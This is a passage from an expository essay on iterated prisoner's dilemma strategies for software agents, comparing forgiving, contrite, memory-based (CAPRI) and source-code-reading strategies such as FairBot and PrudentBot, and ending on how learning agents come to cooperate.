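Molander concluded that an agent can be generous without "the risk of exploitation by the other party". But an agent that forgives defections at the limiting rate of 1/3 earns 0.67 against a constant defector, while the defector earns 2.33. The agent also earns less than its security value, the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever its partner did.

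Molander's conclusion makes sense only under the incentive test. The agent passes that test because the defector would have earned 3 by cooperating. A defender of the strict rule replies that the agent's principal has lost money whether or not the defector also lost. The disagreement is about whether a partner's self-interest counts as protection, and further calculation with the same payoffs cannot settle it.

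The defender can also object that a forgiving agent invites partners to pass off deliberate defections as accidents. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two suitably generous strategies always return to mutual cooperation, which tit for tat and grim trigger may fail to do, but it concedes that one might regard departures from cooperation "not as noise or error but as ploys".

Forgiving has the advantage here because the limit on q does not depend on telling accidents from ploys. Against an agent with q = 0.1, a partner that defects once and then resumes cooperating gains 2 points and can expect to lose 2.7 in the next round, leaving it 0.7 points worse off whatever excuse it gives. The agent loses 3 points and can expect to win back 1.8, for a net loss of 1.2.

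At exactly q = 1/3, however, the partner loses nothing from the ploy, while the agent loses 1.67 points. A partner that repeats it every second round averages 3 points per round, while the agent averages 2.17. Hilbe and colleagues' stricter 2015 definition of a partner strategy rules out this case. A designer can avoid it by choosing a slightly lower q, but a spiteful partner can still do a lot of damage while losing little itself.

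Several simulations in which strategies spread by earning more than others suggest that forgiving strategies can survive, and that losses to defectors are less serious than the strict side claims. In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund let a population evolve from a mixture of strategies that react, with some error, to the partner's last move. Constant defectors took over at first, then ran out of cooperators to exploit. A small remnant close to tit for tat displaced them and was then replaced by generous tit for tat, which cooperated after about a third of its partner's defections.

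Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced this with 121 strategies over 12,000 generations. Tit for tat gave way to strategies with forgiveness of 0.1, then 0.2 and finally 0.3. Grim points out that a tit for tat that never erred would have blocked this evolution, so the success of the forgiving strategies depended on noise. The eventual winner nearly died out before it recovered, shrinking to less than a trillionth of its original share. Grim estimates that a real population would have needed hundreds of trillions of members to keep one such player alive.

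When Grim placed the players on a grid, where they dealt only with their neighbours and copied the most successful of them, the best strategy forgave two thirds of defections, twice the safe limit. A constant defector would average 3.67 points a round against this strategy, more than it could get by cooperating. The result may suit populations where most neighbours are alike, but it is poor guidance for an agent that must deal with strangers.

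Newer work also finds that too much forgiveness can undermine cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated noisy populations of a thousand or more players with a steady supply of new strategies. These populations reached the highest possible payoff in every version of the prisoner's dilemma tested, including some where cooperators gave up 95% as much as their partners gained. Smaller populations often stopped cooperating after they had started, typically because chance changes made the reciprocators too lenient and defectors then took over. In large populations, new strategies maintained diversity, which slowed this drift.

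### Other ways to recover from a mistake

Generous tit for tat forgives at random. Other strategies get back to cooperation by different means, and some give away less to defectors.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. This means it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one of two such agents defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, because the agent that cooperated got 0 and switches, while the one that defected got 5 and repeats its move. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. They recover from a misread move in the same way. At an error rate of 1%, two copies average 2.95 points per round.

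Its weakness is that it tries to restart cooperation after every round of mutual defection. Against a constant defector it cooperates every second round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, as much as a cooperator would. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) shows that the strategy is stable only if T + δP is less than R + δR. With T = 5, this condition fails for every δ up to 1, so defecting gives a strictly higher payoff in any game that may end. Mistakes make defection the better choice in an endless game too. At an error rate of 1%, a constant defector still averages 3 against the strategy, but a copy of the strategy averages only 2.95.

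Win-stay lose-shift therefore fails the security, rival and sucker tests, and it barely passes the incentive test, and only in an endless game. It would do better if the temptation payoff were lower. It also has an advantage over the forgiving strategies: after it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, which stops the neutral drift that tit for tat allows.

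Generous zero-determinant strategies are the friendly counterpart of extortion. Instead of claiming a multiple of the partner's gain, they accept a multiple of its loss, measured from the payoff for mutual cooperation. With a factor of 2, the relation is:

3 − agent's average = 2 × (3 − partner's average)

One strategy that enforces this relation always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it also defected. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates in two out of nine rounds on average and scores 0.78 per round, while the defector scores 1.89. These scores fall short of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by 2.22 and 1.11, which is the two-to-one ratio the relation requires.

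This strategy passes the incentive test against every partner. If a partner averaged more than 3, the relation would put the agent above 3 as well, which is impossible because the two players' averages can't add up to more than 6. If the partner averages exactly 3, so does the agent, which closes the loophole in generous tit for tat at its limit. However, the agent can never finish ahead of its partner. The strategy fails the rival test by design, and it fails the security and sucker tests against a constant defector. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) adds that, if the game may end, a generous strategy of this type must start by cooperating and can never be the first to defect.

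Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which of these strategies survive in a population. They used a simplified game in which cooperating means giving up some payoff to give the partner a larger benefit, and they assumed that differences in payoff affect survival only weakly. In this game, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists every possible invader if its shortfall is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its partner's, where N is the size of the population. The limit is 1.97 for a hundred players and approaches 2 for larger populations. Strategies within the limit lose to extortioners in direct matches, but they still replaced them in the population because they earn much more from one another. When any strategy with a memory of one round could appear, the population spent more than 100 times as long near these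 robust strategies as expected by chance.

Contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, comes closest to satisfying both sides. It tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected when it was in good standing and its partner was not. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. The agent defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

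If A defects by mistake against B, A falls into bad standing. In the next round, B can defect without losing its own good standing, while A cooperates and accepts the punishment. This restores A's standing, and both cooperate from then on. Each agent earns 5 in one round and 0 in the other, so neither comes out ahead, and each has 1 point less than it would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation. Plain tit for tat fails to restore cooperation because A would retaliate in the following round against B's justified punishment.

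A constant defector never regains good standing, so contrite tit for tat loses 1 point to it in the first round and defects from then on. In an endless game with rare mistakes, contrite tit for tat passes the security, rival and incentive tests and fails only the sucker test, as tit for tat does without noise. The next table compares the strategies. The second column assumes 1% of moves go wrong and both agents see every move correctly. The other columns assume an endless game with no mistakes.

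| Strategy | Each of two copies | Agent against a constant defector | The constant defector | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | Sucker |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | Sucker |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 | Sucker |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.9 | 1.4 | Security, rival, sucker |
| Generous zero-determinant, factor 2 | 2.93 | 0.78 | 1.89 | Security, rival, sucker |
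| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 | Security, rival, sucker (and incentive if the game may end) |

On these figures, contrite tit for tat gives a designer nearly everything that forgiveness offers without the steady losses to defectors. But it repairs only the agent's own mistakes, a limitation the table does not capture. If a plain tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, the contrite agent punishes it, the partner retaliates, and the two alternate defections as two tit-for-tat players would. A generous agent would eventually let one of the defections pass. This probably explains why *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found generosity highly effective with partners that had not adapted to noise, and contrition more effective with partners that had.

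The more serious limitation is that the two agents must agree on who is in the wrong. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation as a defection. A now records B as being in bad standing, so A defects and counts its defection as justified. B records this defection as unprovoked and punishes it, and A records the punishment as a new offence. The agents then take turns defecting, each justified by its own record, and average 2.5 points until another error occurs.

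Boerlijst and colleagues describe a strategy called prudent Pavlov that recovers from both kinds of error. It behaves much like win-stay lose-shift but waits for two rounds of mutual defection before it cooperates again. Since it does not track the partner's standing, the two agents cannot disagree about who is in good standing. A constant defector can exploit it every third round, though, which leaves the agent with an average of 0.67 per round and the defector with 2.33, the same as for generous tit for tat at Molander's limit.

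The order of moves also matters. In many dealings the parties take turns, as when one firm delivers and the other then pays. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that when two win-stay lose-shift players move in turn, a single error starts a repeating cycle of defection and cooperation that only another error can end. Contrite tit for tat still works here, and it or a closely related strategy dominated by the end of all the turn-taking simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues.

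Software agents could avoid some of these problems by keeping a shared log of their moves, so that both work from the same history and assign the same standings. But a log that records a delivery as two days late doesn't settle whether the delay counts as a defection, and agents that judge this differently will each find the other in bad standing.

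## The case that an agent can be safe and cooperative at once

Contrite tit for tat recovers from its own mistakes and gives a constant defector almost nothing, but it needs both agents to agree on who is in the wrong. Some game theorists hope to avoid that condition. They argue that safety conflicts with forgiveness only because most of the theory studies agents that remember a single round and know nothing about their partners' code. A longer memory helps an agent tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one, and an agent that can read its partner's code may not have to guess which it was.

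### Why one round of memory is not enough

A deterministic strategy that remembers only the previous round consists of four replies, one for each possible outcome of that round, so only 16 such strategies exist. To be safe, an agent must defect after two of these outcomes. If it cooperated and its partner defected, it must defect next, because otherwise a constant defector would get 5 points in every round. It must also defect after mutual defection, because otherwise a constant defector would get 5 points every second round.

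To cooperate with copies of itself, the agent must cooperate after mutual cooperation. The only remaining choice is what to do after it defects and the other player cooperates. Cooperating then makes the strategy tit for tat, and defecting makes it grim trigger. Cooperation breaks down under both when moves sometimes go wrong, so no deterministic strategy based only on the previous round can be safe and also keep up cooperation despite such errors.

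Murase and Baek searched every deterministic strategy with a memory of up to three rounds for friendly rivals. A friendly rival cooperates with a copy of itself almost all the time as errors become vanishingly rare, and it is safe, meaning that no partner can get ahead of it in the long run. To check safety, they mapped which histories can follow which when the partner is free to make any move, then examined every loop of histories that a partner could keep the agent in. A strategy is safe if, in every loop, the agent defects alone at least as often as it cooperates alone.

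| Rounds remembered | Possible strategies | Friendly rivals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 | 1 in 8,192 |
| 3 | About 1.8 × 10^19 | About 7 trillion | About 1 in 2.6 million |

Among strategies with two rounds of memory, 7,639 cooperate reliably with their own copies and 2,144 are safe, but only eight do both. Safety and forgiveness therefore conflict in almost every strategy, and a designer who wants both has few to choose from.

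A friendly rival passes the security, rival and incentive tests, and fails only the sucker test. By definition, it averages at least half of the two players' total payoff. That total is between 2 and 6 in any round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a friendly rival averages at least 1, its security value, and its partner averages at most 3.

Murase and Baek note that a friendly rival keeps its two properties in any game where mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome and a player who defects against a cooperator gets a higher payoff than the cooperator. This includes the snowdrift game, a relative of Chicken in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In that game, however, a friendly rival fails the security test against a constant defector, as imitate-if-better does in Chicken.

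### Correcting one's own mistakes

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, had already searched the strategies that base each move on the previous two rounds. They also required a strategy to exploit unconditional cooperators, which prevents neutral drift towards unconditional cooperation. Four strategies met all their conditions, differing only in what they do after both players err in the same round. They recommend TFT-ATFT, short for "tit for tat and anti-tit for tat".

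An agent with this strategy plays tit for tat until it notices that it has made a mistake. It then does the opposite of its partner's last move until mutual cooperation returns. It has to remember the last two rounds so that it can compare its last move with the one tit for tat would have made.

Suppose that A and B both use the strategy and A defects by mistake. In the next round, A defects again and B copies A's mistake. A then does the opposite of B's defection and cooperates, while B copies A's second defection. In the round after that, A cooperates again and B copies A's cooperation. In the three rounds before cooperation resumes, each agent earns 5, 1 and 0 points in some order, for a total of 6. Each would have earned 9 if both had cooperated throughout.

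A partner cannot exploit this routine because only the agent's own mistake starts it, and the partner cannot cause that mistake. If the partner responds to the agent's peace offering by defecting twice in a row, the agent goes back to tit for tat. Yi and colleagues conclude that an agent can announce the strategy in advance without risk. This matters for software because a company that sells an agent widely can hardly keep the agent's behaviour secret.

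The strategy also competed with all 16 one-round strategies in a simulated population with an error rate of 1%. It took over almost all of the population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. However, none of its competitors was a friendly rival, so this was an easy test.

### The five rules of CAPRI

With three rounds of memory, an agent can recover faster. Murase and Baek singled out one three-round strategy because people can state it in plain words, and named it CAPRI after the initials of its rules:

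1. Cooperate if both players cooperated in all three remembered rounds.
2. Accept punishment after defecting from mutual cooperation by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. Punish a partner that defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

The next table follows two such agents through a mistake.

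| Round | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, accepting punishment | Defects as punishment | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |

Each agent loses 1 point from the mistake, compared with 3 points under TFT-ATFT. No friendly rival can recover faster, because B has to defect at least once to stay safe. Contrite tit for tat follows the same path but has to track each player's standing, whereas CAPRI needs only the last three rounds of moves.

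A two-round version of CAPRI would be open to a simple attack.

| Round | A (two-round version) | B (attacker) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defects as punishment | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects again | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |

After round 3, A remembers only that it defected in round 2 and that B defected in round 3. The record would be the same if A had made a mistake and B had justly punished it, so A treats B's defection as punishment and cooperates. B can repeat this every four rounds and average 3.25 points, while A averages 2. Since B does better than it would by cooperating, the two-round version fails the incentive test as well as the rival test.

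If A has three rounds of memory, it also remembers B's defection in round 1. No rule for forgiving a defection applies to that history, so A defects in round 4. To restore cooperation, B must then defect alongside A for two rounds and cooperate in the next while A defects, which gives A 5 points.

The order of moves seems to matter for other strategies too. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of players who react to their partner's last few moves, without requiring the players to be rivals. A longer memory raised average cooperation, but only if players could respond to the order of those moves and not just their number.

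### What errors do to the guarantee

The proof that two CAPRI agents cooperate assumes that errors are vanishingly rare. The strategy's action table shows that if either agent makes another mistake in the three rounds after the first, the record no longer fits any forgiving rule, and both agents defect until one of them cooperates by accident.

Let ε again be the probability that an agent's move goes wrong. In each round, one of the two agents errs with probability about 2ε, and another error follows within three rounds with probability about 6ε. Both agents err in the same round with probability ε². The pair therefore falls into mutual defection with probability about 13ε² per round (2ε × 6ε + ε²) and leaves it with probability about 2ε. For every round of mutual cooperation, the pair is in mutual defection for about 6.5ε rounds.

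At an error rate of 0.1%, this hardly matters, and each agent averages about 2.985 points. At 1%, the average drops to about 2.86, compared with 2.91 for two generous tit-for-tat agents at q = 0.1 and 2.98 for contrite tit for tat. CAPRI's advantage over generous tit for tat is that it doesn't keep losing points to a constant defector. Its only advantage over contrite tit for tat is that it needs no record of standing.

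Misread moves do far more harm than wrong ones. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation as a defection. A punishes B, B takes the punishment for a mistake and punishes A, and A now thinks B has defected twice. Within a few rounds both agents are defecting, and they stop only when one of them cooperates by accident. If agents make wrong moves 1% of the time, that takes about 50 rounds, and each agent loses about 100 points from one misread move. More reliable agents, which make wrong moves only 0.1% of the time, would each lose about 1,000 points.

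If agents misread moves as often as they make wrong ones, a pair of CAPRI agents spends about half its time in mutual defection and averages about 2 points a round, less than the 2.25 that two agents would get by tossing coins. Yi and colleagues likewise say that TFT-ATFT copes with misreadings only if they are much rarer than wrong moves. A designer should therefore use CAPRI only where both agents share a reliable log of their moves.

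Where errors are common, a designer may do better to give up the strict guarantee. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) presents a strategy for error rates of up to 10%. It starts with a version of tit for tat that overlooks unprovoked defections unless they are significantly more frequent than noise would explain. Meanwhile it builds a model of its partner, and later switches to the best reply to that model. The strategy outscored earlier tournament champions against a library of 239 strategies. However, it did not reliably cooperate with copies of itself, so Hutter made it return to forgiving play under certain conditions, which lowered its tournament scores only slightly.

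Like tit for tat, CAPRI is safe only if the game is long. An outsider can defect once against each copy of a company's agent and leave.

### Friendly rivals in populations and groups

Murase and Baek (2020) also tested CAPRI in simulated populations, usually of 50 players with an error rate of 0.1%. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 3. New players mostly used strategies that react to the partner's last move, and one newcomer in a hundred used CAPRI. CAPRI became dominant across almost the whole range of benefits, population sizes and error rates that they tried. It did poorly only in populations of two and at an error rate of 0.001%, where partner strategies as a group were more common than CAPRI, although no single partner strategy was.

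They also proved that no newcomer has a better than 1 in N chance of taking over a population of N friendly rivals. Ordinary partner strategies have this protection only in large populations, and ordinary rivals have it only in small ones.

These simulations gave CAPRI an advantage by supplying it ready-made. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) instead made all the deterministic three-round strategies available. In a population where everyone plays everyone else, friendly rivals made up only about 0.1% of the players. Forgiving strategies that score the same as a friendly rival can replace it by chance, and another friendly rival takes a long time to appear.

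The result changed in a population divided into 1,000 groups of two. Players met only members of their own group but sometimes copied strategies from other groups. A strategy then had to avoid losing to its neighbour and earn enough with its own kind for outsiders to copy it. Friendly rivals did both. They became the most common type as long as new strategies appeared often enough, and cooperation came close to 100% even when its benefits were small.

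Friendly rivals are rare, but that is a minor obstacle for a designer, who can install CAPRI without waiting for evolution to find it. Drift is more of a concern, because if customers choose agents by their results, they have no reason to prefer CAPRI to an agent that earns the same but is easier to exploit. Over time, the population may lose its protection.

Larger groups need a longer memory because it is harder to tell why someone defected. When one player in a group of three defects against another, the third cannot easily tell whether the defector is punishing a mistake or attacking. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, note that a friendly rival in a group of n players must remember at least n rounds. Their extension of CAPRI remembers 2n − 1 rounds, which is five for three players and seven for four. It compares how often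 each player has defected since the last round of full cooperation, and those who have defected most accept punishment until the numbers are equal.

At an error rate of 0.01%, groups of two, three and four such players cooperated fully 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of the time. Murase and Baek expect that any fixed error rate may limit group size. They have not proved that newcomers cannot take over a population that plays in groups of three or more, but none of the five million random strategies they tried for groups of three had a better than neutral chance of doing so.

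### Reading the partner's code

Memory protects an agent only after its partner has had a chance to defect. In a program game, each agent reads the other's source code before acting, so it can protect itself even in a single meeting. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is safe but brittle, because two versions that differ by a single character will defect against each other.

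An agent could instead run its partner's program to see what the partner will do. But if the partner does the same, each program has to run the other, which runs the first one again, and neither finishes.

FairBot avoids this problem by searching for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects against it.

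Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, each having proved that the other will. This is not obvious, since both might have defected for lack of a proof. The argument, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a system of axioms can prove. If the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, they can also prove P.

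Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot could prove that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and P would be true. This reasoning relies only on how the two programs work, so the statement "if P is provable, then P is true" follows from the axioms. By Löb's theorem, P also follows from the axioms, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and it cooperates too.

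The argument never assumes that either program cooperates, so it isn't circular, though it looks that way. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then the axioms also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the starting assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L means. The axioms therefore prove L, and P follows.

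FairBot passes all four tests in a single meeting. It never receives the sucker's payoff, so it gets at least 1 point, it never gets less than its partner, and its partner never gets more than 3. Two FairBots still cooperate with each other, even if they were written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms.

A small change to FairBot's code can easily make it exploitable. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with FairBot. JustBot usually behaves like FairBot, but a program can exploit it by cooperating only with FairBot's exact code and defecting against every other program.

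### PrudentBot and the price of proof

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 points when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because many things that "cooperate" unconditionally in real life are not agents that anyone owes anything. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

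To check that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that false statement, so PrudentBot has to rule out inconsistency. It needs the extra axiom to do so because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.

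None of the four tests requires an agent to exploit CooperateBot, but Yi and colleagues required this because it helps prevent neutral drift.

A program that defects whenever it finds no proof that its partner will cooperate will still defect against partners that would have cooperated but are too complicated for it to analyze. Barasz and colleagues construct a series of progressively slower versions of FairBot. Any program of the type they study that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the slowest of them.

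They also show that no program can do best against every partner, since someone can always write a partner that rewards or punishes the program for an arbitrary feature of its code. They warn that their setting is artificial, because the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

### Simulating the partner with a small risk

The ε-grounded FairBot runs its partner's program after all, but avoids the endless loop by taking a small risk. With probability ε, it cooperates without looking. Otherwise it runs the partner's program against itself and copies the result. (Here ε is a number the designer chooses, not an error rate.)

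When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends with probability ε at each step, and the program that ends it always cooperates. Each earlier program copies the result of the run it started, so both cooperate with certainty. With ε = 0.05, a chain takes 20 steps on average.

Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 5% of the time. It averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 points per meeting, a loss of 0.05, and DefectBot averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. Generous tit for tat with q = 0.05 would produce the same long-run averages, and it passes and fails the same tests as the program.

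The limit on safe generosity is also the same. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4, which allows ε to be as high as 2/3. With a temptation payoff of 5, the limit is 1/3, and above that a partner that defects occasionally at random would average more than 3.

A designer can make the loss as small as desired by using more computation. With ε = 0.001, the program loses a thousandth of a point to a defector and needs chains averaging 1,000 steps. With ε = 0, two copies would run each other forever. Programs that rely on simulation therefore have to accept some risk in order to cooperate, though a tiny risk with almost no loss is enough.

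The table shows the average payoff of each program in a single meeting, with ε = 0.05.

| Agent's program | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against ε-grounded FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot, demanding certainty | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 1 |
| PrudentBot, accepting 95% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
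| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

The two versions of PrudentBot show how demanding certainty can prevent cooperation. The original cooperates only if it can prove that its partner would certainly defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only 95% of the time, so the original PrudentBot defects against it and gets 1.2 points. Oesterheld's version accepts a partner that defects against DefectBot with at least a probability the designer chooses. If that probability is 95% or lower, this PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, and each gets 3 points.

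With that change, FairBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with one another. They also cooperate with a fourth program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its partner's. Oesterheld takes this as a sign that the approaches are robust, since designers who never coordinated could still produce compatible agents. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

### More players and larger programs

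The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate the other two, and each of those simulations could start two more. A simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so for any ε below one half the number can grow without end.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by treating the simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program draws a random number of earlier rounds, then runs all the programs as if in those rounds. The first imaginary round requires no further simulation, so the process ends. A program cannot tell whether it is running for real or being simulated by another program, so it cannot behave well only when others are checking.

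Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers. Such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it to. The theorem fails without shared random numbers, as a story about three pirates with 30 gold pieces shows. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off gets 14, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The threat of lawyers should therefore deter all three from running off.

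But suppose one pirate's program has a 3/4 chance of running off, using the same random number in every simulation. Each of the other programs then predicts the theft only three quarters of the time. Without shared random numbers, their predictions are independent, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The dishonest pirate averages 10.75 pieces, more than an honest one. If the other two responded by running off as well, the dishonest pirate would still get about 10.66.

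The folk theorem for agents that can read each other's code, like the one for repeated games, allows very unequal deals, so it doesn't tell agents which deal to choose. Barasz and colleagues note that their programs turn more complicated games into bargaining problems but don't solve those problems. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any party worse off, are one proposal for addressing them.

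A more practical obstacle is that most of today's agents are large neural networks rather than short programs. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. Without a proof, FairBot would defect, even if the network would have cooperated. A strict agent like this would therefore refuse to cooperate with almost every agent now in use.

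Simulation avoids the need for proofs, but the agent must be able to run an exact copy of its partner, including the partner's instructions and anything else that affects its behaviour. Few companies would give a stranger all of that. The partner must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real meeting. This is true of a short program that receives identical inputs in both cases, but an agent with access to a clock or the internet might notice a difference.

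Language models may offer a compromise, since they can read code without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters, so that an agent acts on what its partner's code appears to do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about programs that play such games. Formal proofs are also becoming easier to produce, at least for short programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove the outcome of every pairing among eight programs. Researchers wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced others.

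However, an approximate reader cannot give a strict guarantee. If it mistook 15% of defectors for cooperators, it would average 0.85 points against them, and they would average 1.6. The ε-grounded FairBot has a similar weakness, but its designer sets the size of the loss and no partner can increase it. A partner trying to exploit an approximate reader can write code meant to be misread, so the reader's accuracy on ordinary programs is weak evidence of how well it would do against hostile ones.

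## The case that learning agents cooperate because they can be exploited

Designers can write strategies such as CAPRI and programs such as FairBot by hand, but most of today's agents get their behaviour from training. When each agent trains only to raise its own score, the prisoner's dilemma usually ends in mutual defection. Some researchers in multi-agent learning think that agents can escape this result by being exploitable, which a demand for strict unexploitability would rule out. A partner can exploit an agent that adapts to it, and agents that try to exploit each other this way may push each other into cooperating.

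### Why an agent without regret defects

Many learning algorithms guarantee "no external regret". External regret is how much more the agent would have earned by repeating its best single action in every round, against the same moves the partner actually made. An algorithm has no external regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the match goes on, whatever the partner does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best single action is always defection. It would have earned the agent 2 more points in each round of mutual cooperation and 1 more in each round in which the agent cooperated alone. Therefore:

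external regret = 2 × rounds of mutual cooperation + 1 × rounds in which only the agent cooperated

The agent's regret is at least as large as the number of times it cooperated. If its regret is 200 points after 10,000 rounds, it cooperated in at most 200 of them, or 2%. As regret per round falls to zero, so does the share of cooperative moves. In a long match the agent passes the security and rival tests, but two such agents earn only about 1 point a round each.

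The calculation is flawed because it holds the partner's moves fixed, when a real partner would have responded to the defections. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the agent's earnings with what another strategy would have earned once the partner had reacted to it. The next table applies both measures to matches of 100 rounds.

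| Pair | Each agent earns | Always defecting against the same moves | External regret | Best strategy if the partner reacts | Repeated Policy Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat agents | 300 | 500 | 200 | 302 | 2 |
| Two constant defectors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A constant defector earns only 104 points against tit for tat, not the 500 in the first row. The only profitable change is to defect in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, and that gains 2 points however long the match is.

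The new measure permits cooperation but doesn't favour it, since two agents that always defect also have no regret. It is also harder to keep low, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so against every partner. In one of their examples, the partner cooperates or defects forever depending on the agent's first move. The agent can't know in advance whether this partner rewards or punishes cooperation, and it can't correct a wrong first move. Their guarantees therefore apply only to partners whose memory of old events fades, which excludes grim trigger.

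The condition is much stricter for the simplest of their algorithms, which minimises a local version of the measure. In a two-player game, the partner's chance of cooperating can vary by only about 7 percentage points, whatever the agent has done. A reaction that weak can't make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gives up at least a point each time it cooperates. Another of their algorithms covers more useful partners, including tit for tat with occasional random moves, as long as those partners change their strategies slowly.

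Liu and colleagues tested the local version in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the highest payoff, but only if both players do it. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, the players converged more often on the better of the game's two equilibria. The stag hunt is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round.

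### Training against a mixture of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma itself, without a special measure of regret. The researchers, mostly at Google, trained small neural networks that read the whole match history before each move. These networks can adapt to a partner during a match without changing their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is called in-context learning.

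Each match lasted 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a player who defected alone got 2 and the other got −1. A learning agent played half of its matches against another learning agent. In the other half, it played against a fixed strategy whose choices depended only on the previous round. This strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it faced.

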